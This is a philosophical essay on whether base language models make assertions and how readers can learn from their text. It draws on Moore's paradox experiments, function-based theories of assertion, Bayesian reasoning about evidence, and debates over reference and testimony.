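In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that some sentences can be true but are absurd to assert, such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." This can be true because it can rain without the speaker believing it. The usual explanation for the absurdity is that someone who asserts that it is raining represents herself as believing it, which she then denies. The absurdity disappears if she is only reading the words off a worksheet.

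In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (October 2026) reported what they describe as the first test of the paradox on language models. They tested eleven models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, plus Claude Haiku 5.5, running each once with step-by-step reasoning and once without. None of the twelve is listed as a base model, so the results bear on base models only indirectly.

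The researchers gave each of 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed", three endings: a harmless one ("but that's okay"), one that produced Moore's paradox ("but I don't believe that") and a contradiction ("but it isn't"). They asked the models to imagine that a woman called Robin had sincerely said each sentence, and to judge whether what she said made sense. Overall, the models accepted the harmless sentences most often, the Moore sentences less often and the contradictions least often, which is the same order as in people's judgments.

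To test whether models had learned only that the wording is odd, Zheng and colleagues kept the words the same and changed what Robin was doing. In the new version, a teacher has asked pupils to read a sentence aloud from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads that the side gate is closed and adds that she doesn't believe it. The models accepted Moore's sentence more often in this version than when Robin asserted it, by 53 percentage points with reasoning on and 40 with reasoning off. Acceptance of the harmless sentences rose by only 6 and 15 points, respectively. For most models, then, the judgement depends on whether Robin is asserting or reading.

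The last experiment tested whether the models reach these judgements by thinking about what a speaker in Robin's position could say. The researchers described twelve situations, which differ in the facts, in Robin's evidence, in her beliefs and in what she is doing. For each situation s, a model rated how likely Robin was to utter each of four sentences u. These ratings give a speaker, S(u | s). Separately, for each sentence, the model rated how likely it was that Robin was in each situation when she said it. These ratings give a listener, L(s | u). If the listener reasons about the speaker, the two should fit together:

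L(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S(u | s)

P(s) is how common the situation is to begin with. If Robin would never say the sentence in some situation, S is 0, so L is also 0 for that situation, however common it is.

Suppose Robin has seen good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but can't shake the feeling that it isn't, and so believes it isn't. Most of the models that Zheng and colleagues tested rated "The skywalk is not safe" as something Robin could say, in line with her belief and against her evidence. When rating what a speaker could say, the models mostly followed the rule "assert only what you believe". Many of them accordingly ruled out "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it" as something she would say. Yet when given that sentence and asked where it might have come from, the same models rated Robin's situation as a possible source. With reasoning on, such mismatches occurred in 27 to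 58 per cent of the situations that the models had ruled out when rating what a speaker could say, depending on the model family. Only four of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting produced no mismatches.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned Moore's paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers. The models' written reasoning suggests this explanation, because when Robin's sentence came without context, they rejected it in 70 per cent of the reasoning chains by citing a rule, such as that sincere assertion implies belief, or by naming the paradox. Zheng and colleagues warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

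Even perfect scores would have left open whether the models make assertions. Every question in the study is about Robin, so a model that always answered correctly would have shown that it represents the rule that binds her, but not that the rule binds the model. Representing a rule is different from being subject to it. A football commentator can explain the offside rule even though it doesn't apply to him, and a tourist can be fined under a parking rule she has never heard of.

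A base model might well do respectably on a version of the test that doesn't involve asking it questions. Researchers could compare the probability it gives to "but I don't believe that" when a character is speaking sincerely and when she is reading from a worksheet. If the probability were much lower in the first case, the model would have learned how the rule shapes what people write. Understanding a rule might be part of what makes it apply, but it can't be enough, because this rule would apply to the model only if the model were making statements of its own.

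### Cooperation and respect

Mahrad Almotahari argues in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* that language models can't assert because they can't cooperate. He starts from Grice's later work on conversation, in which speakers cooperate by being informative, relevant and clear, and by saying only what they have good grounds for. Almotahari thinks cooperation requires "discursive respect". A speaker has discursive respect for someone if she is disposed to give proper weight to that person's conversational goal when deciding what to say, and to act accordingly. This kind of respect needn't involve admiration. Almotahari takes it from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, whose examples include a boxer's respect for his opponent's left hook.

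The argument has six steps:

1. A speaker has to have discursive respect in order to be cooperative.
2. Present-day language models can't have discursive respect.
3. So they can't speak cooperatively.
4. Anything that makes assertions must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that fully successful human assertions do.
5. Being able to pass on knowledge in that way requires being able to speak cooperatively.
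6. So present-day language models can't make assertions.

Almotahari supports step 2 with a claim about fairness. If you and I share a project, and you take my goals into account while I ignore yours, I am taking advantage of you. Anyone who receives respect within a shared project therefore has to return it. If language models had discursive respect for us, we would owe them respect in return. He holds that we owe them no such respect, and infers that they have no discursive respect for us.

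This is the weakest part of the argument as applied to chatbots, because people who are unsure whether a chatbot takes their goals into account are likely to be equally unsure what they owe it. With a base model, we can support step 2 without settling what anyone owes to machines. Suppose a traveller wants to know which platform her train leaves from, and she types her question into a story about a clerk who enjoys sending people to the wrong platform. A good continuation names the wrong platform. If the clerk in the story is kind, it names the right one, provided that the network has the information. Her goal is the same in both cases, and it affects the answer only through what the text suggests about the clerk.

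Steps 4 and 5 are about abilities, so they don't rule out assertions to people the speaker has no wish to help. A hostile witness answers the lawyer's questions as unhelpfully as he can, and his answers are still assertions, but he is able to cooperate and does so with other people. Almotahari also follows Grice in treating uncooperative speech as possible only against a background of cooperation.

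Almotahari concedes that it is partly a choice of terms to reserve "assertion" for a particular way of passing on knowledge, in which a person gives her word. This brings back the worry about the airport loudspeaker, since one could say it makes "quasi-assertions" that serve passengers just as well. Almotahari replies with a dilemma. If passing on knowledge by quasi-assertion depends on cooperation, then the six steps apply to it as well, and language models can't make quasi-assertions either. If it doesn't, then it differs from the way people pass on knowledge when they give their word. The dilemma is a good reply to the charge that the dispute is merely verbal. But it doesn't show that only the human way deserves the name "assertion", and a theory that requires less of a speaker's attitudes might still include some machines.

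### What the sentences are for

Animals have hearts today because pumping blood helped their ancestors survive, so pumping is the heart's function, and the thumping noise it makes is a side effect. Signals can have functions in the same way. A honeybee that has found nectar returns to the hive and does a dance whose angle indicates the direction of the flowers. Hives in which the dance matched the direction found more food, so the dance has the function of matching it, even if no bee intends anything.

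Peter Graham, and Mona Simion with Christoph Kelp, define assertion by its function, which they hold is to produce true beliefs in hearers. On this view, people keep making assertions and listening to them because assertions are true often enough to be useful. This looks like the most promising theory for showing that a machine can make assertions, since a function can come from any process that keeps some outputs and discards others, and training a network is such a process.

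Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, make a function one of two requirements for assertion. The other, that the people a system deals with can sanction it, matters here only if a base model meets the first. With its premises spelled out, their argument about base models is:

1. Only something that produces outputs with a descriptive function can make assertions.
2. Outputs have a descriptive function if the process that shaped them favoured such outputs for being true or informative.
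3. Pretraining favours outputs for being statistically probable as continuations of a text.
4. So the outputs of a base model have no descriptive function, and a base model can't make assertions.

Premise 3 follows from how training adjusts the network. All of the network's tendencies are there because they lowered its penalty on the training documents.

These habits can pull away from the truth, as an invented example shows. Suppose that many documents contain the words "For a man of his time, Napoleon was", and that 70 per cent of them continue with "short" and 30 per cent with "average". (He was in fact about average height.) If the network can't tell these documents apart and gives "short" a probability of q and "average" the rest, its average penalty is:

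−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

The average penalty is lowest, at about 0.61, when q is 0.7. A network that gave "short" a probability of only 0.1, in line with the historians, would have an average penalty of about 1.64, and training would push it back towards 0.7. The network can therefore give the myth more probability than the truth without failing at its task. If it is reporting anything, it is correctly reporting the mixture of documents.

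Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, distinguish between estimating how text is distributed and predicting the right response to an input, and point out that these goals often conflict. In this example, a model meant to tell someone how tall Napoleon was should put nearly all its probability on "average", but a model meant to estimate the distribution of these documents should not.

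In most cases the probable word is also the true one, but that doesn't give the outputs a descriptive function. A heart's thumping accompanies its pumping even more reliably, and making noise still isn't the heart's function. An output's function depends on which of the two features, probability or truth, explains why the training process kept it. In pretraining, truth explains this only when it makes the text easier to predict.

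A better objection is that a continuation may inherit the function of the sentences it is modelled on. Encyclopedia writers put "Canberra" after "The capital of Australia is" because Canberra is the capital, and the network learned the pattern from them. Similarly, a photocopy of a railway timetable arguably keeps the timetable's function of telling passengers when trains leave.

Unlike a photocopied timetable, most continuations have no original, as Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) also point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. The patterns in a new sentence also come from people who were doing very different things, including joking, lying and setting quizzes. If outputs inherited functions from the texts they were modelled on, it would be hard to explain why a continuation in the style of an encyclopedia inherited only the encyclopedia's. The inheritance view is most plausible when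 a base model reproduces a passage word for word, and in that case it is natural to say that the original author made the assertion.

Williams and Bayne suggest another source of functions. People use chatbots in many of the ways they do only because the answers are informative often enough, which helps explain why chatbots continue to exist. This is a good point about assistants, but companies keep base models mainly as material for making assistants, so a base model's survival usually depends little on anyone relying on its sentences. If an organization ran a base model as an answering service and kept it only as long as the answers were true, the outputs might acquire a descriptive function, but from the service rather than from pretraining.

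### Internal states about the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière pose a stronger challenge to the argument, although they set aside the question of whether language models perform linguistic acts. They ask how a network that has only processed text could have internal states that are about anything outside text. Part of their answer is that training can select internal states because they keep track of things in the world. The clearest cases come from fine-tuning on people's preferences, where developers can reward a model for being factual. But Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that pretraining alone may do the same in limited domains. Documents contain hidden tasks, such as answering a question correctly, and success at these tasks depends on something outside language. They hold that when an internal state selected in this way helps cause an output, the output is also connected to the world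 and has a meaning that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation.

To assess the proposal, suppose a network's training documents include thousands of chess games with commentary. The next move depends partly on where the pieces are, so training the network to predict it might well produce an internal state that is active when White has a bishop on c4. That state would have the function of tracking the bishop. If the network then continues a commentary with "White's bishop is on c4" because the state is active, the sentence seems to have the function of describing the board.

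An internal state can have a function that involves the world without passing that function on to the sentences it helps to produce. For example, some of the games might have commentary by a comic character who always puts the bishop one square to the left of where it is. The network can use the same internal state that tracks the bishop to predict that he will say "White's bishop is on b4" when it is on c4. The state still tracks the bishop correctly, but training favours the false sentence over the true one. Similarly, a good liar has to keep careful track of the truth.

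The harder case is a domain in which the documents are nearly always right, such as multiplication tables. Training rewards the network for "56" after "7 × 8 =", and "56" is also the true answer. We can't separate truth from probability by looking for documents in which they differ, because there are hardly any. Philosophers of biology face a similar problem with frogs. A frog will snap at any small dark thing that moves past, and in its pond such things are nearly always flies. Many say that the function of snapping is to catch flies, because flies fed the frog's ancestors, and hitting small dark things helped only when they were flies. By the same reasoning, the function of the network's output is to match the text, because being true helps in training only when it leads to a match.

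I think this favours Butlin and Viebahn, but not decisively. Philosophers disagree about the frog, and someone could follow Coelho Mollo and Millière and hold that the network is also selected for success at the hidden task, which in the multiplication tables means getting the answer right. At most, that would give outputs a descriptive function in a few well-behaved domains. Butlin and Viebahn still wouldn't count those outputs as assertions, because they also require sanctions. Having a meaning that doesn't depend on interpretation wouldn't make the outputs assertions either, because questions, jokes and lies have meanings too.

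### Are the theories too human-centred?

Almost all of these theories began as descriptions of people. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever suspect that this has distorted the theories, which they call "parochial" and "too anthropocentric". They predict that philosophers who abstract away from the human details will find a notion of asserting or saying that fits machine learning systems.

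Williams and Bayne doubt it. Someone would first have to work out the more abstract theory and then show that it is better than the existing ones by standards that both sides accept, and they point out that Cappelen and Dever do neither. They also doubt that the existing theories are too human-centred in the first place. (Their own proposal is that chatbots make proto-assertions, which have some of the features of assertion.)

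The complaint has some force against Grice. A theory that requires a speaker to intend that her hearer recognize her intentions would exclude some small children, and it would be rash to rule out every machine on that basis. But descriptive functions don't depend on these details of human psychology. They are abstract enough to apply to bees, and a base model's sentences still seem to lack them outside a few narrow domains.

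Any more abstract theory of assertion would still have to distinguish asserting from pretending and quoting. Williams and Bayne note that a chatbot appears to switch between them, and that researchers rely on this when they complain about invented facts but not about invented stories. A base model's continuations contain such differences too, but they are differences between the simulated speakers. For a theory to count the network itself as asserting, there would have to be a difference of this kind in what the network does.

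| What assertion requires | Who proposes it | Does a base model qualify? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three intentions towards a hearer | Grice | No | The network has no hearer in view |
| A decision to say what one does or doesn't believe | Bernard Williams | Probably not | Even if it has beliefs, nothing suggests that it decides whether to voice them |
| A proposal to add to the common ground | Stalnaker | No | Only the simulated speakers share a common ground |
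| Liability to defend or withdraw a claim | Brandom, Marsili | No | Only the simulated speakers defend or withdraw claims |
| A rule such as "assert only what you know" | Williamson | Probably not | Training applies a standard of prediction, which false sentences can meet |
| An ability to speak cooperatively | Almotahari | No | A reader's goals affect the output only through the text |
| A function of being true or producing true beliefs | Graham, Simion and Kelp, Butlin and Viebahn | No, with possible exceptions in narrow domains | Training favours probable text |

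The theories differ more over assistants than over base models. In a talk on machine communication, Neri Marsili argued that artificial utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertoric force to different degrees, which would explain why people feel both that language models can assert and that they can't. For base models, the function account leaves the most room for doubt, in sentences like "7 × 8 = 56", where nearly everyone who wrote the training documents tried to get the answer right and did.

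## Can readers learn from text that nobody asserts?

Someone who has forgotten what 7 × 8 is can type "7 × 8 =" into a base model and read the right answer, "56". If the model asserted nothing, it is less obvious how she learned this from it. People learn a great deal from footprints and fuel gauges, which assert nothing, and a base model's text might inform its readers in the same way.

### Indicators and informants

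Paul Grice described a kind of meaning that needs no speaker, which he called natural meaning. Red spots, for example, mean measles. In an example from Green's *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, the green crust on a bronze statue means that the statue has stood outdoors for decades. Unlike the meaning of a sentence, natural meaning can't be false. If a patient with red spots turns out not to have measles, his spots never meant measles, even if the doctor thought they did. But the sentence "He has measles" means the same thing whether or not he has measles.

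In 1990 the philosopher Edward Craig made a related distinction between two ways of learning from a person, which Mahrad Almotahari quotes in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*. An informant tells me something, while an indicator lets me work something out by observing it. The same person can be both. Suppose a man at a bus stop says that the last bus has gone, and his accent shows that he grew up in Glasgow. He is an informant about the bus and an indicator of where he grew up, which he may not want me to know. Almotahari suggests that language models might be indicators, like reliable clocks, though he adds that some animal signals don't fit either category well and may be a better comparison.

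A base model's text could be an indicator because it can depend on the facts, roughly as a tree's rings depend on the weather. For example, zoologists discovered that octopuses have three hearts and wrote it down, other people repeated it, and training adjusted the network to predict what they had written. If octopuses had two hearts, people would have written "two", and the model would most likely have produced "two" as well.

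But the dependence is much looser than natural meaning requires. Writers make mistakes, the network learns some facts badly, and the software draws tokens at random. So we need to ask how strongly the text indicates the fact.

### How much one sentence should change a reader's mind

Let T be the claim that octopuses have three hearts, and let S be the event that the continuation contains this claim. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a reader should assign to T once she has seen S:

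P(T | S) = P(S | T) × P(T) / [P(S | T) × P(T) + P(S | not T) × P(not T)]

P(T) is her prior, the probability she gave the claim before reading. P(S | T) is how often the network writes claims of this sort when they are true, and P(S | not T) is how often it writes them when they are false. Suppose her prior is 0.5. With rates of 0.9 and 0.1, her updated probability is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), which is 0.9. With rates of 0.6 and 0.5, it is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.25), or about 0.55, so she has learned almost nothing. The table adds a third case, and all of the rates are invented.

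| The prompt begins | Written if true | Written if false | Her belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An encyclopedia entry on octopuses | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| A story told by a boastful sea captain | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| A list of popular mistakes about the sea | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two rates. A network that wrote true claims only 9 per cent of the time and false ones 1 per cent of the time would be as good an indicator as the one in the first row, because the ratio is 9 in both cases. For the captain's story the ratio is only 1.2. In the third row it is below 1, so the sentence is evidence that the claim is false.

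Every row uses the same network, and the rates differ because the prompts differ. A reader who doesn't know the prompt therefore can't tell how the sentence should change her belief. If she thinks the text is equally likely to have come from the encyclopedia entry or the list of mistakes, the two possibilities cancel out and her belief stays at 0.5.

She can recover some of this information from the text itself. Suppose the continuation also contains a sentence that she already knows to be true, with the same rates as the others. She should then be 90 per cent confident that the continuation came from the encyclopedia entry. If the sentences are otherwise independent, reading the claim about the hearts should raise her belief in it to 0.82.

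A reader also needs to know how someone chose the text. Suppose a friend ran the encyclopedia prompt 20 times and showed her only a run that produced "three hearts". If a false claim has a 10 per cent chance of appearing in each run, it has an 88 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 20. A true claim is almost certain to appear. Seeing the sentence should then raise her belief only to about 0.53, compared with 0.9 for the same sentence when the friend ran the prompt once.

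### How the truth of continuations depends on context

TruthfulQA, a benchmark that Stephanie Lin and colleagues published in 2021, was an early attempt to measure how often models repeat falsehoods learned from their training text. *TruthFlow* (2025) reports that it has 817 questions in 38 categories, each with a best answer, several other correct answers and some incorrect ones. Many of the questions are about popular misconceptions, such as what happens to people who crack their knuckles. As with the myth about Napoleon's height, a network can make these errors because it has learned its training text well, so more training on the same text won't necessarily remove them.

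Scores on the benchmark are easy to misread as evidence about base models. For example, the "base" models in *TruthFlow* are chat models without the paper's method of correcting their answers.

Context can make errors more likely even when no popular misconception is involved. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that true statements tend to appear near other true ones, and false statements near other false ones. If so, a network could predict text better by tracking whether a document is mostly true or mostly false. The paper tested Meta's base model Llama 3 8B on sentences about which language a person speaks, and found that false sentences earlier in the text affected its predictions, as the hypothesis implies.

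The sentences in a long continuation are not independent pieces of evidence, because one false sentence, whether it was in the prompt or the model happened to sample it, can make later ones less reliable. For the same reason, a reader can use the sentences she can check as evidence about those she can't.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested whether further pretraining makes a base model better at following the truth when the context calls for it. The prompt contained example claims that were obviously true or obviously false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan". Because the true examples also sounded true and the false ones also sounded false, a model could pick up on either what is true or what sounds true. The test claims were common misconceptions or surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. A model that had picked up on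 what sounds true would get these wrong.

Performance didn't improve steadily during pretraining. The models switched back and forth between the two patterns, which the paper calls "mode-hopping", so a later version of a model may be worse at this than an earlier one. The test concerns how a model continues a series of examples, and it doesn't give the rates for an ordinary encyclopedia entry. Still, the result is discouraging for readers, who have the most to learn from surprising truths. A model that follows what sounds true will do badly on those, even though it will do well on claims that readers would have believed anyway.

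### Make-believe and measuring devices

Readers of a base model's text usually read "Octopuses have three hearts" as if somebody had written it to tell them about octopuses, without thinking about rates. Mallory accepts that the outputs of current chatbots are literally meaningless, and uses the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of fiction to explain this way of reading as a form of make-believe.

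When children pretend that a carpet is lava, the carpet is a prop, and its edges determine where they must imagine the lava ends. A prop doesn't have to be made for the game. Walton imagines cracks in a rock that happen to spell out the start of a story about three bears, and he holds that we could enjoy it as a story even though nobody wrote it. Mallory holds that a chatbot's text is a prop of this kind. Users imagine a character saying these things, but they would recognize, if asked, that no such person exists.

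Mallory's main argument is that the alternative explanation makes people out to be foolish. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary watched him build the chatbot ELIZA for months. After a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of delusion. But if she had believed the program was a new intelligent being, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night. Mallory thinks it more likely that she was absorbed in a fiction and wanted privacy, as someone crying at a play might.

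Some make-believe teaches people about the real world. If I say that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, I invite you to imagine Italy as a boot, and you learn where the town is. According to Mallory, a pocket calculator works similarly. We treat the marks on its display as answers to our questions, and we learn from them because they match the correct results. A Ouija board also gives answers within a game, but nothing connects them to the facts. What we can learn from a machine therefore depends on how it works, including how reliable its data are and whether it is more likely to produce true sentences than false ones.

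The account suits base models well. The character the reader imagines is the simulated speaker, and the encyclopedia writer is as fictional as the sea captain. To learn about octopuses, the reader has to believe that the speaker's claim is also true outside the fiction, which is sensible with the first prompt in the table and a mistake with the third.

A reader who finds the sentence in a guidebook and assumes a person wrote it isn't playing any game. Mallory accepts that such readers are mistaken about what they are reading. It is less clear whether they can still gain knowledge. He compares them to someone who wrongly believes that the film *Fargo* is based on real events and learns from it that Fargo is in North Dakota. Philosophers who think knowledge requires only a reliable source are more likely to call this knowledge than those who think the believer needs good reasons of her own.

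Mallory's article likens chatbots to scientific instruments, and Mallory (2025) repeats the comparison in the title of a later chapter, *Large Language models are stochastic measuring devices*. A stochastic device gives partly random readings. For example, a bathroom scale might show a slightly different weight each time the same person steps on it. Averaging 50 readings gives a better estimate of the person's real weight, provided the scale doesn't consistently read too high or too low.

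By contrast, running the octopus prompt through a base model thousands of times and counting the answers gives a better estimate of the probability that the model assigns to "three". It doesn't bring us closer to the facts about octopuses, because training fitted that probability to documents. Whether the probability is itself a claim, and how well such probabilities match real frequencies, are separate questions. If the comparison with measuring devices is right, a base model measures text directly, and measures the world only as far as the text does.

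In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant similarly concludes that a language model represents a class of texts that its makers treat as appropriate, and doesn't directly represent the world. A base model's makers shape this class when they choose its training documents. They remove duplicates and pages with blacklisted words, and they often judge a page's quality by how closely it resembles trusted sources such as Wikipedia. This filtering may well raise the proportion of true sentences, but a page of false claims written in the style of an encyclopedia could still pass.

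Good instruments also need people to keep correcting them. Freiman and Miller (2020) illustrate this in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* with the history of the thermometer. Early water and mercury thermometers agreed at 0 and 100 degrees but gave different readings in the same lukewarm bath. Scientists looked for likely causes of the disagreement, adjusted the instruments to reduce it, and used the best ones to build the next generation. Pretraining does not correct a model against the world in this way, so a reader who wants to use a base model as an instrument has to do this work herself, for instance by giving it many prompts of the same kind about facts she can check.

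### Do the words need to refer to anything?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also think that people can gain knowledge from meaningless text. Their explanation starts with an ambiguous sentence. If someone says "A bat is stuck in the window", the speaker's intentions determine whether "bat" means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. If ants happen to trace the same sentence in the sand, "bat" has neither meaning, but a passer-by will still read it one way or the other by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call what she reads into it "ersatz meaning".

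They recommend choosing the interpretation likely to teach the reader the most. If someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and the answer mentions a bat, she should take "bat" to mean the animal, since the answer would otherwise be irrelevant and plainly false. With a base model, the reader often needs to see the prompt to use this method. "The bat was in the pavilion roof" might continue a cricket club's inventory or a wildlife survey, and someone who sees only this sentence can't tell which reading would be more useful.

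Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that text without meaning can't be testimony, so whatever readers learn from it, they don't learn by taking anyone's word. They leave open how readers do learn from it, and whether a reader who mistakes the text for an assertion loses her justification for believing it. On the first question, the octopus example suggests that a reader who knows the rates can learn from the sentence the way a doctor learns from spots.

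Other philosophers argue that the words do refer. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) point out that people can refer to Aristotle, whom they have never had contact with, by relying on how the rest of their community uses the name. A language model might do the same. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that somebody's intentions still have to determine what the words mean. If Sita overhears the remark about the bat without knowing which kind it was, and reports it in the same words, the first speaker's intentions determine what she has reported. A network has learned "bat" from millions of people who meant different things by it, so it is hard to say whose intentions could determine what the word means in a new sentence.

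Steffen Koch, whose argument Green summarises, relies on the causal theory of reference, which says that a name refers to whatever somebody first gave it to, and that later speakers pick it up from earlier ones. The theory usually also requires each speaker to intend to use the name for the same thing as the person she got it from. Koch considers a weaker requirement, that the speaker does not intend to use the name differently, which a network with no intentions at all would meet.

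Green thinks Koch's requirement, that a speaker not intend to use a name differently from others, is too weak. If someone who has used the name "Barack Obama" several times tells us that she didn't intend to refer to anyone, we start to doubt that she was referring to him. She would still meet Koch's requirement, since she didn't intend to use the name differently. Green prefers to require an intention to use the name as others do, which the speaker needn't consciously have in mind.

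Green's own argument that the words have meaning does not rely on intentions to refer. J. L. Austin used the term "phatic act" for uttering words as words of a certain language, in keeping with its grammar. Green could do this with the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing what it means, as long as he treats the first word as a noun and the second as a verb. What he utters still means that the dog barks. Dust that settles into the same shape contains no words, because grammar had no influence on how it settled. Language models are highly sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they produce real words with their usual meanings. He thinks that Mallory and others wrongly infer, from the fact that nobody meant anything by the words, that the words themselves have no meaning.

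This is a good reply to the ant example, and it makes Mallory's make-believe less necessary, at least for explaining how the sentences can be about octopuses. It doesn't fully resolve the ambiguity of "bat", which can mean the animal or the equipment, because grammar doesn't determine which is meant. But many sentences have only one sensible reading in context, and few readers will doubt what "Octopuses have three hearts" means.

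Readers can learn from the text without settling this dispute. A sentence can be evidence that octopuses have three hearts if it appears more often when they do than when they don't. This holds even if its words refer to nothing, just as the crust on a statue can be evidence without referring to anything. And if the words do refer, it doesn't follow that anybody asserts anything with them. Green takes no position on whether language models can assert.

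### Libraries and librarians

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2024) ask whether language models are more like libraries or like librarians. A library gives visitors access to what other people have written, while a librarian can also tell them things herself. On the library view, a model's sentences can contain plenty of meaning and information, which came from the people who wrote its training documents.

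Lederman and Mahowald hold that a model's text gets its meaning from the documents the model was trained on, partly because the process that produces the text is sensitive to whether people could understand it. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye present this view, it rests on an analogy with a photocopier. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what the book means, although the machine intended nothing.

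Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a copier preserves meaning only because it hardly changes the text, and a careless copy of *Silent Spring* could contain so many errors that Carson's meaning was lost. They also doubt that the network is sensitive to whether people could understand its text. If everyone who wrote the training documents had spoken a language with English spelling and grammar but very different meanings, the network would have received the same documents, learned the same weights and produced the same outputs.

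The last point seems weaker than the first. A photocopier would also have made an identical copy of *Silent Spring* in that world, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies have meanings. So a process can pass on meaning without responding to it. It matters more how much of the original meaning survives when the network builds a new sentence out of patterns from many documents, and this will vary. The network easily preserves a well-known fact about octopuses but may lose what a particular zoologist meant by a carefully qualified remark.

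The comparison with a library is also incomplete, because visitors use a book's title, author and place on the shelves to decide how far to believe it, and a continuation doesn't come with these. The prompt can partly replace the place on the shelves, because it shows what kind of document the text is meant to belong to. It can't replace the author's name, and even if the continuation includes one, the network may have predicted that too.

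### Is an informative sentence an assertion?

Drivers learn from a fuel gauge, though it asserts nothing, so informing people isn't enough to make an assertion. But a gauge doesn't produce sentences, and perhaps a declarative sentence that informs its readers is an assertion.

The philosopher Peter Pagin has a theory close to this, which Pagin (2012), in *Assertion, inference, and consequence*, calls "the informativeness account of assertion". In the summary by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an assertion is an utterance that is prima facie informative, and an utterance is informative if it is made partly because it is true. This involves two things:

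- The speaker believes firmly enough that the sentence is true, and utters it partly for that reason.
- The hearer responds by becoming more confident of what the sentence says, and ends up with a confidence above 0.5.

A reader of the octopus entry can easily do her part. Even if her credence starts at 0.3, the rates of 0.9 and 0.1 raise it to 0.79, whereas the captain's story would raise it only to 0.34. The speaker's part is harder. In one sense the network does write "three hearts" partly because it is true, since the truth explains what the zoologists wrote. But Pagin requires a speaker who believes the sentence and utters it for that reason. Even if a network had such a belief, it would still write "two hearts" in a list of mistakes.

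A defender of base-model assertion could point to the words "prima facie". Liars make assertions without believing them, and Pagin allows for this by saying that the two parts normally, but not always, accompany certain surface features, such as a declarative sentence and a typical intonation. A base model's text has these features too, apart from the intonation, so the defender could argue that it is also an assertion, with an abnormal origin like the liar's.

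But the ants' sentence in the sand would then count as well, since it is declarative and a trusting passer-by might believe it. To exclude it, the account has to require a speaker whose sentences normally come from belief, even if a particular sentence doesn't. A liar meets this condition. Whether the network does was the original question, so the surface of the text can't settle it.

Mark Jary's theory, which the encyclopedia also describes, uses two safeguards to distinguish assertion from other ways of passing on information. People penalise misleading assertions, and hearers consider what the speaker believes and intends instead of simply accepting what she says. Readers of a base model's text should also protect themselves, but thinking about the apparent writer's motives won't help much, because there is no such writer. They do better to ask about the prompt and the training documents,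 as they would ask about a gauge's wiring.

### The airport loudspeaker

Almotahari's airport announcement example comes from Freiman and Miller, who use it to argue that some machines do more than indicate. They think it shouldn't matter whether an employee or a computer announces the gate, since the message has the same function, sounds the same to passengers and gives them knowledge for the same reason.

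The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, whom Freiman and Miller quote, calls automated announcements "fake testimony". But she agrees that passengers needn't change their minds about the gate when they discover that the speaker is a machine, because the announcement still passes on what is known. Other philosophers have proposed that a machine can assert only if it can be insincere, as an automated phone line is when it tells callers they are third in the queue whatever their real position. Freiman and Miller reject this requirement because it would exclude the loudspeaker. They propose the term "quasi-testimony" for an output that meets two conditions:

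1. People designed the machine to produce this output in a way that sufficiently resembles testimony to those who receive it.
2. The output conforms to an epistemic norm that is borrowed from, or sufficiently similar to, the norm for human testimony in the same situation.

A base model's text may meet the first condition because it looks just like human writing, although the model's makers designed it to resemble all kinds of writing, not testimony in particular. The text fails the second condition because pretraining does not require sentences about gates to be correct, whereas the airport requires its announcements to give the right gates.

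In 2020, Freiman and Miller listed differences between human and machine assertion, two of which no longer hold for language models. They wrote that machines aren't imaginative or playful, and that their outputs follow a script for a limited context. Those limits helped make the loudspeaker trustworthy, because a machine that can only announce gates will never announce one as part of a joke, whereas a base model writes both jokes and announcements, and does so in the same way.

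Freiman (2024) later suggested three conditions for "AI-testimony", a notion meant for conversational systems. The content must be a proposition, the system must generate and deliver it with no other human directly involved, and people must perceive it as similar to a human's output. None of these conditions involves a norm, so a base model could meet them with a true sentence from an encyclopedia entry, a false one from the list of mistakes or a line from the captain's story. The category may be useful for other purposes, but it doesn't distinguish assertions from other text.

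Almotahari replies to the loudspeaker example that a machine that can't cooperate doesn't pass on knowledge the way people do when they give their word. This reply applies to the airport's computer as much as to a base model. A forum post, *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, questions the appeal to similarity more directly. It argues that identical texts can come from very different thought processes, and that how a reader should respond to a text and its publisher depends on where the text came from. It also argues that people who publicly assert something should stake some of their reputation on it.

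Sanford Goldberg's objection is about who is responsible for a particular message. A thermometer's makers may vouch for it in general, but none of them vouches for its reading that a child's temperature is 38.2°C. Someone who says that a clinic is open does vouch for that claim. Freiman and Miller answer with a scene based on a comic film. A policeman on his rounds asks how his wife is, and his question reaches her through a paperboy, a woman hanging out laundry and a neighbour. The reply, "She's fine", comes back along the same chain. Freiman and Miller hold that the policeman has received testimony, even though the messengers are responsible only for passing the words on accurately.

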